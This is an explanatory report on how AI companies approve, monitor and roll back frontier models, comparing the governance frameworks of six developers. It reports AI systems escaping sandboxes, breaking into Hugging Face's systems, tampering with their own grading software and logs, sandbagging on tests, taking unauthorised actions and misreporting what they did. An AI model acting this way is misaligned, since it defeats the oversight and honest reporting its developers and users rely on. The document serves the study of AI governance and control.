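# Internal approval, reporting lines and change requests in the governance of powerful AI models

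## What internal approval of an AI model involves

Internal approval is the procedure by which an AI company's own staff, executives and directors decide whether a model may be trained further, used by employees, released to the public or changed after release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all govern their frontier models, those at or near the limit of what AI can do, partly in this way. These procedures matter a good deal because hardly anyone outside the company has a veto. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

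Internal approval is based on approval gates, points at which work on a model may not continue until a named person or body agrees. A company must decide where to put its gates, who rules on the work at each one, what evidence they see, and who employees can go to if they disagree.

### One model from training to update

Engineers first train a language model on a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so the company then adjusts its behaviour in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong, describes the steps. Staff train the model on good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training software adjusts the model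 to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, others whether it is safe or whether users like it, and the weight engineers give each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

A company can require internal approval before a training run starts, or at intervals while it continues, because a model can cause trouble before release. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model still in training exploited a fault in the network settings and gained limited internet access from an isolated environment, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Eight days later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that frontier reinforcement learning runs should not continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed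 by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. OpenAI described them as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

The next step is testing. In 2025 OpenAI ran candidate models through sets of questions on mathematics, coding and conversation, had experienced staff talk to them at length, and paid both outsiders and employees to attack the riskier ones. Finally, it gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's (an A/B test). A test is part of a gate only if a bad result holds something up, and not all of these tests qualified. A bad result on harm by malicious users could block a launch, but OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) mostly to track progress.

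Employees often use a model well before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release. During research, OpenAI relies on sandboxes, closed environments that keep a model away from live systems. Once staff have the model, they can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's messaging service, code and internal infrastructure. IT之家 reported that OpenAI then relies more on monitoring and on the model's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its makers intend. An approval step at this point is easy to leave out because there is no launch date or waiting customer, and the model may become just another tool on the company network.

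A model continues to change after public release, the approval step that outsiders notice. In the year after GPT‑4o entered ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training. If a company approves updates without careful review, its customers will be using a different model from the one it reviewed before release.

### Who may decide, and who may only object

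The fifth kind of decision, undoing a release, came up in April 2025. OpenAI had prepared a GPT‑4o update that scored well on its standard tests and pleased users in the A/B test, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering people, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive acts. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and late that night staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation). On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

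A decision right is the authority to make a given decision, as distinct from advising on it. In this episode, the testers could object, but the decision right lay with others, who weighed the objection against the user data and chose to launch. Sign-off is the recorded agreement that a gate requires. Nobody had to agree specifically that the April model behaved well. OpenAI afterwards undertook to approve model behaviour explicitly before each launch. Under that commitment, someone must respond to a tester's unease before signing off on the release.

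A reporting line is the chain of managers to whom an employee answers. If a tester objects to a launch and their pay depends on the manager who promised the launch date, the objection has to go through the person it inconveniences most. Taking it past that manager to the chief executive or the board is called escalation. A change request is a formal proposal to alter a running system, which someone reviews and approves before it takes effect. The April update included a new reward signal drawn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A change request for that signal would state what it does, why the engineers want it, how they tested it and how to remove it.

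### Two borrowed systems

Change requests come from the management of ordinary computer systems, where a careless alteration can take down a bank's payments or a hospital's records. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* reproduces the definition used by NIST, the American standards body, in which change control covers the proposal, justification, testing and review of changes, including unauthorised ones. Carnegie Mellon University's *CRR Supplemental Resource Guide, Volume 3, Configuration and Change Management* (2016), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the procedure in more detail. Someone files the request in a standard form. The people it affects analyse the likely impact before a review board meets to consider the benefits, the urgency and the risks of acting or doing nothing. Engineers then try the change on a copy of the live system,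 schedule it for a quiet period and watch the result. If it fails, they restore the earlier state at once and meet to discuss what went wrong. If it succeeds, the board closes the request and the altered system becomes the new baseline, the agreed description against which staff judge the next change.

A board may let routine changes through without a meeting, and an emergency board can meet at very short notice to approve an urgent change, such as a security fix. These shortcuts are sensible, but they give people in a hurry a reason to describe their change as routine or urgent.

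This procedure suits AI models less well than payment systems. A baseline for ordinary software lists versions and settings that an engineer can check, but a model's behaviour is not on such a list. In its early assessment of the April update, OpenAI said that several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone may together have weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had an approval step and ran its launch tests, but none of them measured sycophancy.

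The other borrowed system, which risk managers call the three lines model, concerns people rather than changes. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the standard version. In the first line, those who make the product also manage its risks. In the second, specialists in risk, security or legal compliance support and challenge them. In the third, internal auditors examine the work of both groups and answer to the board, which hires and fires their chief. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied the model to an AI company. Research leads and product managers would form the first line, the risk and legal teams the second, and an internal audit unit the third. At the time, he saw no public sign that the large technology companies or the research laboratories had adopted the model, although the large companies did have internal auditors.

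The origins of the three lines of defence model are obscure. Something similar appeared in banking supervision in 1999, and the model spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 per cent said that their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, so its popularity is about the only evidence for it. He also listed familiar complaints that risk specialists are too close to the staff who bring in revenue, may lack the skill to challenge them, and see only what those staff choose to show. Several layers of checking can also leave each layer assuming that another has done the work. The Institute of Internal Auditors concedes that risk specialists who take part in management decisions are "never fully independent from management", whatever the organisation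 chart shows. Most of the people who review AI models inside companies are in roughly that position.

### Frontier safety frameworks

AI companies have added frontier safety frameworks to these general procedures. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what must follow if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Developers had seen larger models turn out to have abilities that nobody had deliberately trained into them, so a company could not say in advance which safeguards its next model would need, but it could say what it would look for and how it would respond. Developers also faced political pressure, as the British government asked leading companies to set out their safety policies before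 the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how such a policy sets conditions for developing and deploying a model. The company tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. It chose them because the harm they could cause would be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches the Critical level if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must then be in place during development too. An internal group reviews the test results and the risk that remains with safeguards in place. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership,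 which decides.

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed its model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By then OpenAI had started to rewrite the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

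How well these frameworks fit with older practice is debatable. In conventional risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, then identifies and analyses the risks, then compares the results with its criteria and reduces any risk that is too high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that emerging safety practices for frontier AI, a field that still lacks a stable scientific consensus, often depart from this process and may even undermine it. An approval gate depends on comparing the analysed risks with the criteria. If the criteria are vague or the measurements poor, the approver is relying on personal judgement, even though the decision is presented as applying a threshold.

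### What would count as control

A company can have every procedure described so far and still be unable to prevent a bad outcome. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which control exists only where an identifiable person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done, all in time to change the outcome. That person must also have something to lose by failing to act. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the subject, and they admit that no theory shows their remedies will work. The test is still useful because anyone can apply it to a particular event.

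OpenAI's April update passes part of this test. Testers partly detected the fault and raised it, but nobody stopped the launch. The company was able to reverse the update within days because it ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version. A developer could not do this with a model whose weights, the numbers that make it run, it had published for anyone to download. When a step cannot be undone, any control has to come before it. The paper also uses the phrase "a claim, not a fact" for any power to stop that nobody has used or tested.

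They also distinguish institutional control from technical control. Institutional control means that someone has the information, authority, independence and time to order a stop, and technical control means that the stop works. Each is of little use alone. A director may have the authority to halt an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools) that no engineer can shut down, and a working off switch doesn't help if the engineer needs permission from someone who can't be reached.

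OpenAI's recent figures cover both technical control and human decisions. IT之家 described a system called the Control Room, which can halt further model output in research work within 35 seconds of a stop order, though someone must first give that order. The system sits in the shared computing infrastructure, so research teams don't each have to build their own switch. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that when the model in training reached the internet that September, monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. These are the company's own numbers, but they describe how people responded to a live event.

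Earlier that summer the delay had been far longer. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke out of their environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood it until an audit in July. A faster switch would have made no difference during those two months, since nobody knew there was a reason to use it. OpenAI has since replayed the incident with its newer monitoring and says it would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach, though a known attack is an easier test than an unknown one.

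### How a rule for employees reaches a model

These procedures are directed at people. An employee who releases a model without sign-off can lose a job, a bonus or a reputation. A model has none of these to lose, which raises the question of how a company's procedure binds the model itself.

A model cannot be trained or released to customers until someone supplies the computers and starts the process, so the simplest way to enforce approval is to make that person wait for it. This works as long as a person must start the next step. An agent that already has access to the company's code and network may take hundreds of steps that no employee starts individually, and the approval that matters is then the decision to grant that access.

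A company can also enforce the rule technically, by blocking network access or locking files for any agent without permission. The rule is then only as reliable as the engineering. At OpenAI, a model in training was not supposed to have an internet connection, but a fault in the network settings was enough to break that rule.

Or the company can train the rule into the model. Anthropic's published principles forbid its models to resist being shut down, and Microsoft has drafted a similar code. An approval gate is supposed to establish, among other things, whether this training has worked, but the evidence may come from the model under review. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in the July incident the agents altered the software that graded them and falsified the logs of their own activity. A reviewer who relied on those scores and logs could have followed the procedure exactly and still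 given approval based on evidence the agents had tampered with.

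## Who signs off a model release

At OpenAI the chief executive makes the final decision on a release, and at Anthropic the chief executive shares it with one other officer. Under both companies' published procedures, before the decision staff test the model, write up its capabilities and the safeguards they have added, and send the results to a small group of senior people. Google, Meta and Microsoft have published broadly similar procedures, while xAI has focused more on numerical limits.

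### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, and to agents for internal use only if the agents are a substantial advance on earlier ones. Publishing a model's weights or letting customers train it further can also require a new review if the existing reports no longer fit. An ordinary update needs no review unless it makes the model unexpectedly more capable. The sycophantic GPT‑4o update of April 2025, released nine days after OpenAI adopted this version of the framework, probably fell outside it, since flattery is not one of the three capabilities it tracks. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, decides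 whether the framework applies in doubtful cases.

Staff start with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations because they can keep up with frequent releases. Each test stands in for a danger that the company cannot measure directly. The questions on biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance an indicative threshold, a score at which the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability.

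To find out how much a determined attacker could get from the model, the testers use a version that rarely refuses requests, at its most powerful settings and with the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out what a model can do.

Staff send the SAG a Capabilities Report containing the scores and anything that affects how to interpret them. The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not and that no further action is needed, or ask for a deep dive, which might involve expert attackers, outside evaluators or even laboratory studies. The scores alone do not determine its decision, since it also considers how well the tests were designed and any other evidence it has.

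A model that reaches the High level also needs a Safeguards Report before release. This report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and the safeguards against each, describes how well those safeguards work, and estimates the risk that remains with them in place (the residual risk). It must also include any notable limitations in the information it is based on.

OpenAI separates harm by malicious users from harm by a misaligned model acting on its own. For malicious users, the report might claim that the model refuses dangerous requests and resists tricks, that monitoring will catch offenders in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. For a misaligned model, it might claim that the model is not capable enough to act alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that the surrounding system would block a harmful action. Many safeguards carry over from one model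 to the next, and OpenAI expects most releases to need few new ones. Much of the reviewers' work must then be checking whether an old argument still holds for a new model.

After reading both reports, the SAG can make one of three findings. If it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, it can recommend release. It can also ask for more evidence that the safeguards work. If it finds them inadequate, it can recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The framework does not list a plain refusal among these findings. Under the framework, the SAG should also keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can. The group's chair makes the final decision on what the SAG recommends, even if a majority of members disagree.

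The recommendation then goes to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, who decides whether to release the model and accepts the residual risk on OpenAI's behalf. Under the framework, this person can decide without the SAG's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The SAG therefore cannot hold up the decision by withholding or delaying its advice.

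There is a reasonable case for the filibuster clause, because a company may need to act before a committee can meet, and the action may be a cautious one, such as withdrawing a model. But the framework already has a fast track for urgent cases, and the clause also covers ordinary releases that are running late. The SAG's approval is therefore not strictly required for a release.

The board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can look into the process, demand reports and review decisions. But the framework does not require a release to wait for the board, and an objection after launch may come too late if the company has already published the model's weights.

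OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, though access to very sensitive information is limited. An employee could therefore discover that the chief executive had rejected the SAG's advice. The company also promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but does not specifically promise to tell the public when it has rejected a recommendation.

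### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI plans to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest OpenAI has published.

Other OpenAI documents from 2026 still relied on the Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, refers readers to the older document for details of who decides on a deployment. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company was still using the Preparedness Framework's levels on 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it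 could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

Practice may already be moving away from the 2025 wording. In November, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass to advance from research to use by employees, and from there to external release. It said that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. The 2025 text makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every deployment the text covers, so "may" could mean that this review is now optional in some cases, or it could be loose drafting in a post that covers several stages at once. The rewritten framework will need to be clearer, because the SAG would have even less influence if the company could skip its review than if the company could only overrule it.

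### Anthropic's procedure

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes its main safety report, called a Risk Report, every three to six months rather than for each release. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. The information in it can be up to 30 days old at publication.

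Anthropic's specialists draft the report. Their colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans to develop or release models. They then share their decision, the report and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

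Usually, the board and the Trust hear about the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report themselves if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models pose much of it anyway. A company could use this argument to justify almost any release while its competitors keep developing theirs, so it makes sense to require more approvals for it. The requirement is weak because the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a "major" role, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are the first to see the finished report. They could probably avoid the extra approvals by basing their case mainly on other arguments.

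A separate provision for individual releases makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions in light of the company's risk assessments. The policy does not define "relevant" or set out what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Both must approve a Risk Report, so presumably either can hold it up, and the officer's duty to approve deployment decisions would mean little without the power to refuse. On paper, therefore, Anthropic has someone below the chief executive who can block a release, while OpenAI does not.

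Compared with a separate report for each model, a periodic report lets its authors consider all the company's models together, revisit earlier decisions and write without a launch deadline. But a new model can reach the public months before the next report, so Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic itself decides what counts as significantly more capable. A series of smaller improvements might never trigger that analysis, although the next Risk Report would cover the result.

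OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel a pair of reports that Anthropic introduced in October 2024. Anthropic switched to Risk Reports when it completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and thought that it rested mainly on trust, but he counted the veto points for senior executives, the board and the Trust among the few provisions likely to matter. According to Anthropic (2026), an amendment in April gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

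### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four companies set out their procedures in frameworks from 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so some details may have changed.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets Critical Capability Levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. These are points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, and the framework allows general release only after an appropriate internal governance body finds that case adequate. The framework does not assign this decision to a named person.

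Under its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta identifies disasters it wants to prevent and assesses how much a model would help someone cause them. If the model would help significantly, Meta classes it as high risk and does not release it until safeguards have reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable a disaster, Meta stops development. Internal and external researchers contribute evidence, and senior decision-makers review it. OpenAI drew partly on this document when it chose which capabilities to track.

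Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is unrelated to OpenAI's document of the same name, staff assess a model before and after safeguards are applied. They send the assessment and a recommendation on release to the executive officers responsible for AI governance. In the recommendation, staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The officers or their delegates make the final decision.

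xAI's *Risk Management Framework* relies more on numbers. To be acceptable for release, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 requests that it is supposed to refuse because they concern dangerous subjects. It should also lie less than half the time on a test that puts it under pressure to contradict what it believes. The framework makes particular employees, called risk owners, responsible for particular risks, but is much less clear about who approves a release.

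The table compares the six procedures as the companies have written them down. "Unclear" means that the framework does not plainly assign the role.

| Company | Who supplies evidence | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Can anyone below the CEO block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | The SAG, with outside experts if it wants them | The CEO or a delegate | The board | No, unless the CEO has delegated the decision |
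| Anthropic | Specialists who draft the Risk Report | Other staff, and usually outside experts | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | The board and the Trust can refuse where their approval is required; otherwise unclear | Apparently yes, the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | Unclear | An internal governance body | Unclear | Yes, the governance body |
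| Meta | Internal and external researchers | The same researchers | Senior decision-makers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Staff who write the recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | The board has general oversight | Yes, the executive officers |
| xAI | Staff who run the tests | Risk owners | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The last column describes formal powers only. A Microsoft officer or a Google council may be able to say no, but the chief executive still runs the company that employs them. The formal power is still useful, because overriding a refusal is an identifiable decision that the board can ask the chief executive about.

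### How much risk is acceptable

Someone has to accept residual risk because no safeguard works every time. If a filter blocks 99 per cent of requests for help with a weapon and people make 10,000 such requests, 100 get through. To judge whether that is acceptable, the company needs to know how many of those 100 requests came from people who could carry out an attack, how much the model's answers helped them and how quickly anyone would notice. Testing can measure the share of requests the filter blocks, but the company has to rely on experts' estimates for the rest.

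OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach, but the framework sets no overall figure for how much risk may remain or how sure the SAG must be. For a claim that the model resists malicious users, the framework suggests looking at how much effort expert attackers need to get past the safeguards, but does not say how much is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, makes this complaint and concludes that the document is not much of a commitment.

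The company's later framework for regulators has a lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The framework's test for release is close to circular, because OpenAI may deploy a model if the residual risk is within acceptable levels, allowing for appropriate safety margins. More usefully, OpenAI must write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. If the case for release depends on attackers not having found a reliable way round the filter, for example, it is clear that the company must reconsider when they find one.

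Anthropic asks whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. In its Risk Reports, the company must assess each kind of threat and the overall level of risk, and must acknowledge significant risks even where other companies' models are just as dangerous. Under this approach, it can release a model it considers risky if it expects enough benefit. Weighing benefits against risks is normal in medicine and engineering, but here the company that weighs them also earns money from the release.

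These reports mostly give their verdicts in words rather than numbers. One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August uses eight claims to assess whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe in high-stakes settings. One claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment did exist, catastrophic harm from it would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Two careful readers could agree with both phrases while having quite different probabilities in mind, and could reasonably disagree about whether the total risk is low enough.

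Companies also use judgement earlier, when they decide which threshold a model has reached. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. OpenAI has similarly treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not show that they had not. This is a sensible way to handle doubt about capabilities, but it settles only which safeguards a model needs. The approver must still decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

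A numerical limit like xAI's removes some of this discretion. Anyone with the test results can see whether a model answered fewer than one in 20 forbidden requests. But a precise limit can still be a poor standard. A model that lies 45 per cent of the time under pressure would meet xAI's limit for honesty. The company also chooses the test, and a model can do well on a fixed set of questions without being safe in general use.

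### What an extra signature adds

If approval depends so heavily on judgement, consulting more people can help, but how much it helps depends on whether they would make the same mistakes.

Suppose that a model has a serious fault and that each of three reviewers has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. Now suppose that all three rely on the same report, which omits the fault 30 per cent of the time. None of them can find the fault when the report omits it, so all three can miss it up to 30 per cent of the time, and in the worst case the second and third reviewers make the fault no more likely to be caught.

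Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. If half of all faults can be found only through the shared report, and the reviewers can look for the other half independently, all three miss a fault about 16 per cent of the time. Adding a fourth reviewer would reduce that only to about 15 per cent, while fixing the report would reduce it far more.

It also matters whether the reviewers can stop a release or only advise on it. With three independent reviewers, there is a 97.3 per cent chance that at least one catches the fault, so the faulty model gets out 2.7 per cent of the time if any of them can block it. If they can only advise, and the chief executive goes ahead despite one warning in ten, it gets out about 12 per cent of the time, more than four times as often.

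However, giving every reviewer a veto would delay many sound models, because reviewers sometimes object to them. If each of the three reviewers objects to 10 per cent of sound models, independently of the others, at least one will object to about 27 per cent of them. Managers would soon look for ways round the veto. These are fair reasons to let someone overrule an objection, but weaker reasons to let that person go ahead without hearing it, as OpenAI's filibuster clause allows.

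At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the decision-makers within each company start from much the same documents. The SAG bases its recommendation to OpenAI's chief executive on the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, and a board committee reviewing the decision would probably start from them too. The SAG can reduce this dependence by ordering a deep dive or asking independent experts for an opinion, but it does not have to do either. At Anthropic, the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust all receive the same Risk Report. They also receive the internal criticism of it, which gives some protection against mistakes in the report that colleagues have spotted. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and could criticise it, though most of them have no part in the decision.

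The model itself can cause a mistake that every reviewer shares. A capable model might recognise that it is being tested and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The Capabilities Report would then understate the danger. Under OpenAI's framework, staff must either find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or assume the highest capability that the model might plausibly have. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Claude may well notice errors that the human authors missed, but its review should not count as an independent signature, because the report assesses Claude models.

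## Releases that were stopped, hurried or disputed

Since 2022, the public has learned of a handful of releases that AI companies changed, postponed or abandoned after an internal review. Insiders say that companies skipped or rushed the review for about as many others. Companies usually announce decisions to change, postpone or abandon a release themselves, while skipped and rushed reviews mostly come to light through leaked documents, lawsuits and former employees.

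### Acting on an uncertain result

In May 2025, Anthropic's tests did not settle whether Claude Opus 4 had reached a dangerous level of capability. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It required the third level, ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's staff had ruled this out for every earlier model. They could not rule it out for Opus 4, but they had not shown that the model crossed the threshold either.

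Anthropic explained its response in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It released Opus 4 on 22 May and applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, which are smaller models that monitor conversations and block help with such weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave its systems, which makes the model's weights harder to steal. The policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Outsiders saw no delay, because the safeguards were ready in time. The approval step changed the conditions of the release, which is probably how it should work most of the time, but this case is little evidence of whether the two officers would have held the model back if the safeguards had not been ready.

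OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August 2026, deciding that it could not rule out that the model was at the Preparedness Framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI published the finding the next day, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and set up software to monitor the model during training and testing.

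The assessment of Astra was preliminary, and OpenAI had not yet formally classified the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its cyberattack capabilities.

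Over the next three weeks, staff gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards good enough for release.

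OpenAI did not say in its announcement what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended, or whether the chief executive or a delegate had accepted the remaining risk.

### What the restrictions on Astra covered

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. It limited only the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, to be followed by security professionals in a programme called Daybreak Blue. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised the model to all paying ChatGPT users within days. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that subscribers complained about even that short wait. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

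The gate changed what customers received, and Astra came out several weeks late. How much of the delay was due to the framework is less clear. The Free Press Journal attributes the delay to the July attack on Hugging Face, after which OpenAI paused some training and rebuilt its safety tools. Astra had no part in that attack, but OpenAI would have wanted much of the same work done whatever level it had assigned to the model.

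The published evidence that the safeguards worked came mainly from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT‑5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring had to deal with the other 8.5 per cent. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks based on the Hugging Face attack, to see whether they would try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT‑5.6 Sol attempted a break-in in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

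According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, ran Astra through simulated security exercises before public release. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on. GPT‑5.6 Sol did this in 6.3 per cent of runs. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway.

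The two sets of tests therefore give different results about which model is better at staying within limits. Missing safeguards can't explain the difference, because AISI ran its tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and OpenAI's test also measured the model without cyber safeguards. AISI noted that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. It may also matter that OpenAI had applied what it learned from the Hugging Face attack to Astra, and then tested the model on tasks based on that attack. A good score on those tasks is weaker evidence that the model would stay within limits in other kinds of situations. It is unclear whether OpenAI had AISI's figures when it approved the release.

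One of the remaining safeguards also had a weakness. OpenAI's monitors look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* discusses concerns that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than earlier models'. The gate did affect the release, but there is reason to doubt that the person who accepted the residual risk had a reliable estimate of it.

### The release that OpenAI abandoned

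OpenAI had planned to put GPT‑6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision. According to the extracts in thezvi's commentary, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

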